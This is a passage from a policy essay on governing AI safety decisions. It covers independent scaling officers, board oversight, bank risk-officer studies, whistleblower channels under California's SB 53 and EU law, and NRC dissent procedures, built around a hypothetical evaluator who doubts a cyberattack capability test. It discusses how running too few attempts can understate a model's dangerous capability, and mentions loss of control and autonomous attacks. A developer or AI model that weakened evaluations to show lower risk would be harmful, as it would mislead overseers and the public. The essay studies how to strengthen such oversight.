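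All of this applies to noncompliance, and at Anthropic the evaluator's complaint would be hard to describe as noncompliance. The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. Even for a test the policy does cover, the relevant promise is to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and the officer would decide whether a handful of attempts per task met that standard. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which seems a more natural first step for someone who isn't sure.

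### Who can remove the officer

The policy contains no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer. Because the officer is a member of staff, the chief executive can presumably do both.

The missing rule may matter less for Kaplan than it appears to. After the listing, a company that the seven co-founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, so Kaplan will share control of Anthropic with the chief executive, who would find it hard to push him out. But as a founder, Kaplan also has more to lose than almost anyone else at the company if a release is late. The missing rule would matter more for a successor from outside the founding group, who would have the same duties but much less power.

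### Proposals for a more independent officer

Nobody seems to have proposed an "independent responsible scaling officer" under that name. The idea combines several proposals, which differ on whether the officer should make decisions or only challenge them.

Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes the most detailed protections in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). The paper's main example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to this group, which decided whether to refer a case to the company's leaders and board. The leaders chose what to do, and the board could overrule them.

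The weakness was that the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members, after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the published framework did not protect anyone from removal. If the Preparedness team saw a danger and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. In Caputo's words, "the board relies on these groups that the CEO controls", even though it needs their information to keep the chief executive in check.

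Caputo takes this remedy from American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, which does not include disagreement over interest rates. The bank funds itself with interest on government securities, so Congress can't threaten its budget each year. Without such protections, a president might press it to overheat the economy before every election.

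An AI company could copy this in three ways. The board would have to ratify appointments to the safety teams, a stronger power than being consulted. Team members would be protected from removal. The company would also fund their work with money that did not depend on its continued growth, so they could oppose the chief executive without risking their livelihoods.

Caputo intended these protections for teams, but they would also fit a single officer. Ratification is probably the weakest, because directors who know little about the candidates will tend to approve the chief executive's choice. Limits on removal matter most during a dispute. Protected funding is also important, since a chief executive who can't dismiss an officer can still deny the officer staff and computers. For an AI company, the fund would have to include computing power. Paying the officer in something other than company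 shares would also help, since the shares may lose value when the officer delays a release.

Schuett proposes a different protection for the chief risk officer, who would report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that published *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, proposes an executive risk officer who advises managers on risk and challenges their decisions. Both roles resemble the one Paul Moore held at HBOS, and his dismissal suggests that a reporting line gives little protection without Caputo's limits on removal.

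Schuett's and SaferAI's officers leave release decisions to business managers, whereas Anthropic's officer shares in them. Unlike an adviser, an officer who must approve a release can delay it without persuading anyone. But an officer who has approved a release has a reason to defend it, and so is poorly placed to receive complaints about it. A company could get most of the benefit of both arrangements by having the officer approve releases and sending complaints about them to someone else, such as the chief audit executive.

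### How independent the board would be

Giving the board sole power to remove the officer helps only if the directors are independent of the chief executive. Anthropic is in a better position here than most companies because the Trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The Trust's members are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

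Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, is less impressed. He reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and he expects the founders to go on largely running the company. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a general good-governance body than an AI safety one. If he is right, a rule that only the board can dismiss the officer would protect the officer in an ordinary dispute with the chief executive, but would help much less in a crisis where the founders and staff were united.

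Under a stronger version, removing the officer would require the consent of the directors whom the Trust elects. Neither Amodei could then take part in that vote, assuming the Trust does not fill the founders' seats.

### The disputed test, with two kinds of officer

Suppose the invented developer appoints a scaling officer with the same duties as Anthropic's. The officer is a good engineer with no other job, and both the officer and the chief executive must approve each release. Nine days before the release, the evaluator brings the officer the complaint about the cyberattack test.

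In one version of the story, the chief executive can remove the officer. By the second day the officer has read the test logs and thinks the evaluator is probably right. A proper rerun would take four days and a lot of computing power, which the research lead controls. The research lead replies that the team ran the test the framework required and that the machines are busy. The officer goes to the chief executive, who says that customers already know the release date and offers to rerun the test the following month.

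The officer could refuse to approve the release, but Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the two of them together and has no procedure for a disagreement. A company that copied the policy wouldn't know whether a refusal would stop a release until an officer tried it. An officer who wants to keep the job will be tempted by an offer to rerun the evaluation later, which is a defensible compromise. If the officer accepts, the evaluator's message is filed as technical feedback. Nobody has reported a breach, so the message doesn't appear in the next quarterly update to the board. The model is released on time, and the directors never hear of the dispute.

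In the other version, only the board can remove the officer, and the officer has a separate computing budget. The rerun starts on the second day without needing anyone's permission and finishes on the sixth. The most likely result may be a score still well below the threshold. The evaluator then has an answer, and the release goes ahead. If the score crosses the threshold, the framework requires more safeguards, which leaves little to dispute.

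The decision is hard when a model scores just below the threshold but the evaluator insists that better tools would push it over. The officer then withholds approval and writes to the risk committee, attaching the evaluator's note and the research lead's reply. The chief executive can still argue for the release, and the directors, who have three days to decide, may agree.

Much of the improvement came from the computing budget. Without it, even an officer with a secure job could have offered the directors only a second opinion, and they would have had to choose between two experts.

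Limits on removal also do nothing for the evaluator if the officer sides with the research lead, because a protected officer can dismiss a good objection as easily as an unprotected one can. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the officer finds half of all objections convincing and that the chief executive always wants to release. An officer whom the chief executive can remove takes a convincing objection to the directors 30% of the time, and a protected officer does so 80% of the time. A company could also require the officer to forward every written objection, convincing or not. Suppose that an unprotected officer would obey this rule 60% of the time and a protected one 95% of the time.

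| | Officer forwards only convincing objections | Officer must forward every written objection |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive can remove the officer | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% | 60% |
| Only the board can remove the officer | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 95% |

On these assumptions, a duty to forward objections helps the evaluator more than job security does, because the officer must forward an objection whether or not they agree with it. This result assumes that an officer without job security would obey the duty 60% of the time. If the figure were 20%, job security alone would be the better choice. The two also work well together, since the duty is easier to carry out for an officer who can't lose their job over it.

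The evaluator remains exposed to retaliation in both versions, because the research lead learns about the complaint as soon as the officer asks about the machines and still writes the evaluator's performance review.

### Chief risk officers in the financial crisis

The closest evidence on whether it matters whom a risk officer reports to comes from banks. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks' share returns and return on equity in 2007–08. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those whose officer reported to the chief executive, which mostly meant losing less.

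More ordinary features of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no significant link with how banks did in the crisis, and some had a negative one. This may be because outside directors before the crisis wanted growth, as shareholders did. An AI company with a respectable, independent board shouldn't assume that it has solved the problem.

Ellul and Yerramilli's study, which found smaller extreme losses at banks with strong risk management, looked at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. Much of their risk management index measures the standing of the chief risk officer, including whether the officer is an executive and one of the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. They measured extreme losses, or tail risk, by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Besides studying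 the crisis itself, they followed banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that a higher index score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

Neither study can show that changing the officer's position would make a bank safer. Boards that insist on hearing from the risk officer are probably cautious in other ways, and a cautious chief executive may be more willing to pay a risk officer well. Such a bank might have avoided the worst mortgages whatever its reporting line. Ellul and Yerramilli's longer period helps because it doesn't depend on one crisis, but a change in a bank's attitude to risk could still affect both its risk officer's status and its losses. Aebi and colleagues study only one crisis, so any habit that the luckier banks happened to share would appear to have protected them.

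The studies also measure harm to the bank and its shareholders, whereas much of the damage from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people. A risk officer could be excellent at protecting the company from losses but do little to prevent harm to outsiders.

Even so, the evidence supports the arrangement that Schuett and Caputo favor. It would be surprising if the officer's standing had no effect, but the size of the effect at an AI company is unknown.

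### Silicon Valley Bank without a risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held a large part of their deposits. In 2020 and 2021 it put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its chief risk officer left the role in April 2022, and no successor took over until about the start of 2023. Interest rates in the United States rose roughly four percentage points in those eight months. The bank failed soon afterwards, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

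According to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank's own model showed in April 2022 that rising interest rates could hurt it more than its limits allowed. The bank responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money on deposit. This lowered the reported risk, although the bank held the same bonds as before. An AI developer could similarly lower the measured risk of an AI model by giving it fewer attempts at a safety test.

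The vacancy was probably not the main cause, because the bank had a chief risk officer when it bought most of the bonds. It looks more like a sign of how little the bank valued the job, which it left empty for eight months. An ambitious bank would not have left the post of chief executive empty that long. Still, a strong chief risk officer might have told the directors that the improvement existed only in the model.

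A company with only one officer for its safety framework risks leaving the role vacant. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain the position, but the policy doesn't name a deputy or set a deadline for filling a vacancy. Barring the company from releasing a major model while the post is vacant would give the chief executive a strong reason to fill it quickly, though it might also lead to a hasty choice.

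### What independence would cost

Caputo expects the main objection to be that safety teams will sometimes get in the way if managers can't easily remove them, and that money and effort spent on safety can't go into useful products. Critics of independent government agencies make a similar argument, and Caputo concedes that the courts have been moving away from such agencies for much the same reasons. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), for example, the US Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

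Caputo replies that these are drawbacks that come with regulation, and that the case for independence is stronger inside an AI company than inside a government. A president is supposed to serve the public, so disputes about agencies concern how best to do that. At an AI company, profit and the public good can conflict, and protecting those who look after the public good is worth some delay. It also helps Caputo's case that voters can't remove an AI company's chief executive, since a large part of the objection to independent agencies is that voters can't remove the people who run them.

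This is a good answer to the general complaint about delay, but a weaker one to the possibility that an officer with a secure job will be too cautious. People will blame the officer for a disaster but hardly ever for a month's delay, and an officer with no shares in the company loses no money by saying no. The remedy is to let directors overrule the officer while keeping the officer's job safe. Caputo's design allows for this because the board stays above the protected teams.

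Isolation is a more practical worry. A chief scientist hears about problems at lunch and in research meetings long before anyone writes them down. An officer with no role in research, whom colleagues see as the board's inspector, may hear only what people choose to report. The officer's papers could be as incomplete as those the HBOS audit committee received. Caputo's approach partly avoids this, because the protected teams would stay inside the company and keep working closely with researchers. The officer would need the same access to records, including test logs, as an internal auditor, and a seat at release meetings.

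The officer can also lose independence by working beside the chief executive for years, even if nobody threatens the officer's job. Regular turnover would reduce this risk, but Caputo criticises the yearly rotation at OpenAI because it leaves little time to build institutional memory. The Federal Reserve's long, staggered terms have the opposite drawback of giving officials more time to lose their independence. A single non-renewable term of four or five years might be a reasonable compromise, since the officer would have no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. Some organisations go further and give engineers a separate chain of command for safety objections, as NASA does with its technical authority.

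Caputo doesn't claim that any of this would be enough, given that Altman outlasted most of the directors who dismissed him and almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by the time Caputo wrote. Caputo therefore thinks government regulation would still be necessary, and would protect the public better than anything companies do internally.

A company that wanted an independent officer would have to decide where to put the officer's protections. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy five times between late February and early July 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose the changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If the protections were only in the policy, a chief executive who wanted a more agreeable officer could propose deleting them in the next version. They would be much harder to delete from the company's certificate of incorporation,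 because in Delaware a change to the certificate generally needs a vote of the stockholders as well as the board.

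## Anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation

Even a scaling officer with a secure job can't protect an evaluator from retaliation by the research lead. Companies try to protect staff by letting them report anonymously, and lawmakers by making retaliation expensive. Both approaches work better for an employee who has seen a crime than for one who thinks a test was too easy.

Many large companies already have a reporting channel, typically a website or phone line run by an outside firm. American law requires listed companies to have one, but how they use it varies widely, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

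### What happens to a report

Suppose an evaluator goes to the website of the outside firm that runs the company's reporting channel nine days before a model release. The evaluator has to choose a category, and the options are probably things like theft, harassment and false accounting. A disagreement over a test fits none of them, so the evaluator picks "other", and the report may go to someone in human resources. Adding a category for safety judgments would cost the company almost nothing.

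An anonymous report is much more useful if the investigator can write back with questions. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, runs a tool that allows this. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can use a secure inbox to follow the progress of their report and answer questions while staying anonymous.

Someone then has to read the report and decide what kind of concern it raises. If in-house lawyers do this, staff may hesitate to use the channel, because the lawyers' duty is to the company, not the employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises this problem. An internal auditor who can consult a technical specialist is probably the best person to read the evaluator's report.

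Secrecy can easily break down during the investigation. The investigator needs the test logs, and if they request the logs of only one test, the research lead will know that someone has complained about it. If the framework required ten tests, the investigator could request the logs of all ten, which takes a little more work but reveals less.

The evaluator needs a reply with reasons before the release. The directors need the same information at about the same time, but they may get only a quarterly summary. A line such as "four safety concerns received, three closed" would count as reporting to the board, but the directors would still know nothing about the cyberattack test. A better form would include a field for any date after which the report would be pointless, and reports with such a date would go straight to the chair of the risk committee.

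A sensible company also bars anyone accused in a report from opening it, investigating it or reading the summary. This rule doesn't quite fit the evaluator's case, because the evaluator disagrees with the research lead's judgment but doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. To cover such cases, the company would have to exclude whoever made the disputed decision, whether or not the report alleges wrongdoing.

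Retaliation often comes later, so someone should check the evaluator's pay and ratings for about a year after the company closes the report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looked for this kind of monitoring at nine AI companies and found no evidence of it.

### Anonymity in a team of three

Leaving a name off the report hides very little when only three people are on the disputed test and the evaluator has already argued with the research lead. If, hypothetically, the research lead assumes that someone who has objected aloud is ten times as likely to file a report as someone who hasn't, suspicion will fall mainly on the evaluator.

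| People who could have written the report | Who objected aloud | Chance the research lead gives to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nobody | 33% |
| 3 | The evaluator | 83% |
| 30 | The evaluator | 26% |
| 30 | The evaluator and four others | 13% |

Even at 26%, the evaluator stands out, since each of the other 29 people would be at under 3%. A research lead with a grudge doesn't need proof to write a slightly worse performance review. The evaluator is much safer in the last row, where several people have objected openly and the research lead can't easily punish them all. So a company might protect its evaluators better by making open objections normal than by improving the software that hides their names.

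The evaluator could leave out details that only the team would know, but a report that just says "some testing may have been inadequate" would give the investigator nothing to look for.

Anonymity can also weaken a legal claim. An employee who sues for retaliation has to connect the punishment to the report, and the company can answer that it never knew who wrote it. An evaluator who has already objected in a meeting may do better to sign the report and keep a dated copy, because the company then can't deny knowing who wrote it. Signing makes sense only if the law protects what the report says.

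### The "right to warn" letter and California's answer

In June 2024, a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier AI safety bill quotes their view that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. They also complained that the companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about AI's risks.

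The letter asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. Evaluators face the same gap in protection when they report risks of this kind.

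California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously. They must give the employee monthly updates and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

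The Institute for Law & AI counted only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met both the computing and revenue thresholds in January 2026. The number is probably higher now.

"Covered employees" have the right to use the channel, meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. An evaluator who tests for dangerous capabilities probably qualifies, although a court could read the phrase narrowly. Contractors don't qualify, though AI companies often use them to test models.

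Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a violation of the law's own rules, which include a duty on the larger companies to follow their published safety frameworks. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a rule. The law therefore protects some dissent, which is an advance on California's older whistleblower law.

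The law probably doesn't protect the evaluator's report. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight", but the disputed test measured whether the model could help a person carry out an attack, with that person in charge. Expert help counts only for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. So even if the evaluator were certain that the model would help criminals shut down a hospital network, that risk would fall outside the definition. The evaluator might argue that a model this good at hacking could also mount attacks on its own, which is plausible by late 2026, but the test didn't measure that.

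The evaluator could instead try to report a violation. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it complies with its framework. If it announced that it had tested the model thoroughly, the evaluator might reasonably call that misleading. But the law exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and the research lead sincerely believes the test was good enough.

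An employee can also use the channel properly and still lack protection, because using it requires only good faith, while the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation is real. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone who reports an honest but weakly supported worry could lose their anonymity, and then their job, with no claim under this part of the law. People with weakly supported worries are often the first to see a problem. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote a report.

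SB 53 gives the employees it protects fairly strong remedies. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up when deciding whether to do so. The judge can also award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's other rules.

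Even if the law covered the evaluator, its deadlines are too long. A company that shares reports with directors once every 91 days has about a one-in-ten chance of doing so in any nine-day period. The monthly update could also come after the release. And because the evaluator does not accuse any officer of wrongdoing, the exclusion rule would not keep the report from an executive who wants the release to go ahead.

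In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. This may be especially useful to an evaluator with nine days left, who has little time to research labour law.

### European rules since August 2026

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, explain the rules in a guide for potential whistleblowers. The directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. The employer must prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report.

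The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel run by an impartial person or department. The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the employee what it has done. Employees can skip this channel and go straight to a public authority. They can go to the press if nobody acts within the time allowed, or immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. California's SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the public.

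The directive still requires a suspected breach of EU law, so disagreement alone doesn't qualify. But the evaluator has a better chance of describing the problem as a breach than in California, because the directive also covers acts that follow the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. A report can also turn out to be wrong, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe it. An evaluator could argue that a test with few attempts and poor tools met the wording of the AI Act's evaluation rules but defeated their purpose. Nobody seems to have tried this argument yet.

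The AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In California, by contrast, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law. People who use the AI Office's reporting tool may wait up to three months for feedback, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

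An evaluator in San Francisco with a Californian contract could probably send a report to the AI Office, since the tool is open to people professionally connected to a model's provider. The main problem is that the directive would not protect them, because it applies only when EU law governs the working relationship. SB 53 would not protect them either, because it covers only reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They would depend on the AI Office keeping their name secret.

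The directive also leaves national laws on classified information in place (European Union, 2024), so it might not help whistleblowers if a government classified what a model could do. National versions of the directive differ, and the Commission found in 2024 that several countries needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further on dissent, though only in its examples of good practice. According to the European Commission, the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, people using the internal channels, and the company not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk, even if no rule has been broken. The forms of retaliation it mentions include "negative evaluations", the punishment an evaluator is most likely to face. However,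 the example on retaliation doesn't cover people who complain only inside the company.

The survey is probably the most useful item on the list for directors, because evaluators can say anonymously that they would be afraid to object without having to raise an objection. If ten out of twenty say so, the directors know that a lack of objections before a release is little evidence that the evaluators have no concerns.

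### Other American laws and bills

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after frauds such as WorldCom's, requires audit committees to set up procedures for receiving accounting complaints, including anonymous ones from employees. This route to outside directors is better than the one in California's SB 53 because the committee itself is responsible for the procedure, but the evaluator has no right to use it.

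New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI models, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The introduced version protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those protections, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Davis Polk confirms that the final act has none.

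The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would ban discrimination in every state against employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups wrote in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of mid-2026, LegiSletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed no action on the bill since it was referred to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

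| Rule | What staff can report | Would it cover the evaluator? | When directors would hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger to the public | A catastrophic risk, with no broken rule needed | Probably not, because a person would direct the cyberattack | Within three months |
| SB 53, violation | A breach of SB 53, including of the company's own framework | Only with reasonable cause to think the test broke the framework | Within three months |
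| EU whistleblower directive | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Perhaps, under an EU contract | No set time |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk, to the authorities | Yes, but as an example of good practice | No set time |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | Accounting and auditing complaints | No | The audit committee sets the procedure |

### Cases since the letter

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how hard it can be to prove that a company punished someone for dissent. Kim joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. According to Claims Journal, Kim says that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions on safety testing. He says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. If that is true, the dismissal both punished Kim and kept his concern from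 reaching people who could act on it. xAI did not immediately comment, and no court has tested the claim.

The complaint says that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts. The worry was about weapons of mass destruction, but describing it in terms of lawbreaking fits California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of unlawful conduct. The governor did not sign SB 53 until the end of the month in which Kim lost his job. Under that law, an evaluator with a similar concern today could describe it as a danger, if the danger were large enough and of a kind the law covers.

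OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in the autumn of 2026 is also in dispute, and the company says they broke rules on sensitive information. Such disputes are common partly because people who worry about a model tend to discuss it, and much of what they know is secret. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could probably find a breach of confidentiality, and an employee who really had leaked secrets could claim to be a whistleblower. SB 53's burden of proof helps because the company would have to show that it would have dismissed the person anyway, for example by pointing to others it had dismissed for similar leaks.

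Some companies also use contracts to keep people quiet. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and says this undermines a reasonable written policy. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports to the authorities, but it doesn't stop a company from enforcing a promise not to criticise it in public.

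Retaliation can reduce a whistleblower's income without ending their career. Americans who sued companies on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act lost about 8.6% of their annual income in the long run, or roughly $6,500 a year, but could expect to receive about $140,000 for coming forward. An AI evaluator who reports concerns under SB 53 could suffer the same loss without any reward.

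### What a busy hotline means

The best evidence suggests that having no internal reports is a bad goal for a company. Many executives say it is their goal, according to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems. A company can easily have no reports if nobody knows that the channel exists.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. In the figures published in 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in reporting, a fairly typical gap between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the following three years and 20.4% lower settlements. Companies with more reports also had fewer outside complaints to the federal agency that handles retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, according to JD Supra.

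*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) argues that more reports show managers trying to get ahead of problems, and don't necessarily mean that the company has more problems. The paper explains this by comparing two families, one of which has a teenager who brings problems to the dinner table.

This is plausible, but the study can't show that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Companies with many reports were also older and more profitable, and good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. The data came from NAVEX, which has an interest in the result, although two million of a supplier's records are much better evidence than a survey. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes notes that little is broadly known about whether hotlines work, and that some companies have compliance programmes that exist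 mainly on paper.

The reports were mostly about problems such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. Managers want to know about theft because it costs them money, but they may be much less pleased to hear that a release should wait. The evidence therefore gives an AI company decent reason to want more reports of misconduct, but only weak reason to expect a hotline to handle dissent well.

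Directors can test a reporting channel by checking whether it receives any safety reports. An AI company with hundreds of evaluators and researchers, many of whom talk to journalists about their fears, should receive some in a year. If the channel has received none, the directors should assume that staff don't trust it or don't know they can use it to raise disagreements.

### Someone to carry the concern

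A hotline's usefulness depends on how closely someone senior follows it. In 2016 British financial regulators began requiring large banks and insurers to appoint a non-executive director as "whistleblowers' champion", responsible for overseeing their whistleblowing arrangements. At an AI company, such a director wouldn't usually investigate reports, but could ask why the company closed a safety report two days before a release. The role would also have helped Paul Moore at HBOS, who couldn't use the bank's channel because he ran it.

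Around the same time, English hospitals began appointing Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who listen to colleagues in confidence and can take their concerns to the hospital's leaders. An AI company could copy this cheaply. The evaluator would talk to a person instead of filling in a web form, and the guardian could tell the chair of the risk committee that someone doubted the cyberattack test, without having to judge who was right. But so few people ran the test that the guardian could not keep the evaluator's identity secret for long. A guardian who reported to an executive would also face the same pressure as the risk officers at banks.

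Some outside services might help with the problem of small numbers. Koivula and Koch describe two, one of which is run by an organisation Koch founded. That service, Third Opinion, lets an employee put questions anonymously to a panel of experts without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could ask whether a handful of attempts per task is normally enough to rule out a dangerous capability. An answer within a few days would be useful before challenging the research lead, and might also persuade the evaluator to drop the matter.

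The other service, Psst, lets people store a concern in encrypted form and hear back only if others raise similar ones. Two people who object together are harder to dismiss or punish than one. But only two other people worked on the cyberattack test, so Psst would help only if one of them shared the evaluator's doubts, knew about the service and used it within the nine days.

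## Appeal procedures for technical disagreement

An investigator can usually settle a report of misconduct by finding out what happened. In the evaluator's case, the parties agree on the facts but disagree about whether such a test could rule out the danger. A hotline investigator would probably close the case without addressing that disagreement.

To settle a technical disagreement, the company needs a reviewer who understands the test and had no part in the original decision, and someone with the power to change that decision has to read the reviewer's conclusion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has procedures that work roughly like this. So does NASA, which rebuilt its handling of dissent after losing a space shuttle in 2003.

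### Objecting before a decision at the NRC

Five commissioners appointed by the president head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and an executive director under them runs most of the staff. The commissioners are the closest equivalent to a company's directors.

Several people must usually agree to an NRC document before a manager signs it. Under NRC (2020), the agency's directive on "non-concurrence", anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can formally refuse to agree. The employee must normally try informal discussion first. If that fails, they submit a form with their reasons and a proposed alternative, and can ask for a written evaluation. Their supervisor then adds comments. A coordinator agrees a summary of the dispute with the employee and writes the evaluation. A senior executive, normally one level above the document's signer, approves the evaluation. Everyone who had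 to agree to the document gets the whole file and can withdraw their agreement.

The manager normally can't sign the document until this review is finished. The review has no fixed time limit, but managers should adjust the schedule to allow a proper one and shouldn't hold the employee responsible for the delay. In the rare cases when a document has to go out sooner, the signer must coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the program. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, recommended this check because signers had previously needed only a "compelling reason" to go ahead.

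If the document goes to the commissioners, the objection must go with it. An AI company could copy this rule almost word for word.

### Challenging a decision already made

Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can challenge it by filing a "differing professional opinion". The program's directive, NRC (2023), sets a goal for each step.

| Step | Who acts | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
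| Screening | The program manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Informal attempt to settle | The employee and the official who will decide | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The same officials, with the employee | 10 |
| Review and report | The panel | 75 |
| Decision | Normally the head of the office that issued the disputed document | 30 |
| Appeal, filed within 15 days | The executive director or the commissioners | 77 |

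The panel normally has three members, one of them from a list the employee can supply. The chair is a senior official, normally from another office, and can't be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. No member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel can't consider the employee's motives or qualifications. The panel and the employee first agree on a written summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one the employee asked.

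The official who decides is usually responsible for the office whose work the employee is challenging. That official can reject the advice in the panel's report but must explain the decision in writing. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. The appeal doesn't require a new panel, and its outcome is final. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal.

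Panels can examine technical assumptions closely. In one dispute over a nuclear plant's broken emergency generator, the NRC's staff had approved a 21-day outage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making*, the panel concluded that the plant's risk model wrongly assumed no other safety equipment would fail or be unavailable during that time. The evaluator similarly objects to a reassuring number that depends on a generous assumption.

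An employee can ask the NRC to publish the case file, though managers decide what to release. The NRC keeps closed files for 30 years and posts them on its internal website. Employees who want to stay unnamed can file through a manager, but the program doesn't accept fully anonymous opinions. That restriction makes sense for a technical argument, since a panel needs to be able to question the person making it.

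### How many people use the procedures

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade after 2004, or two to three a year, and the agency issued 24 decisions on them (NRC, 2014). The agency makes hundreds if not thousands of decisions a year, so a similar procedure is unlikely to swamp a company with appeals. But the number may be low partly because some staff were afraid to file.

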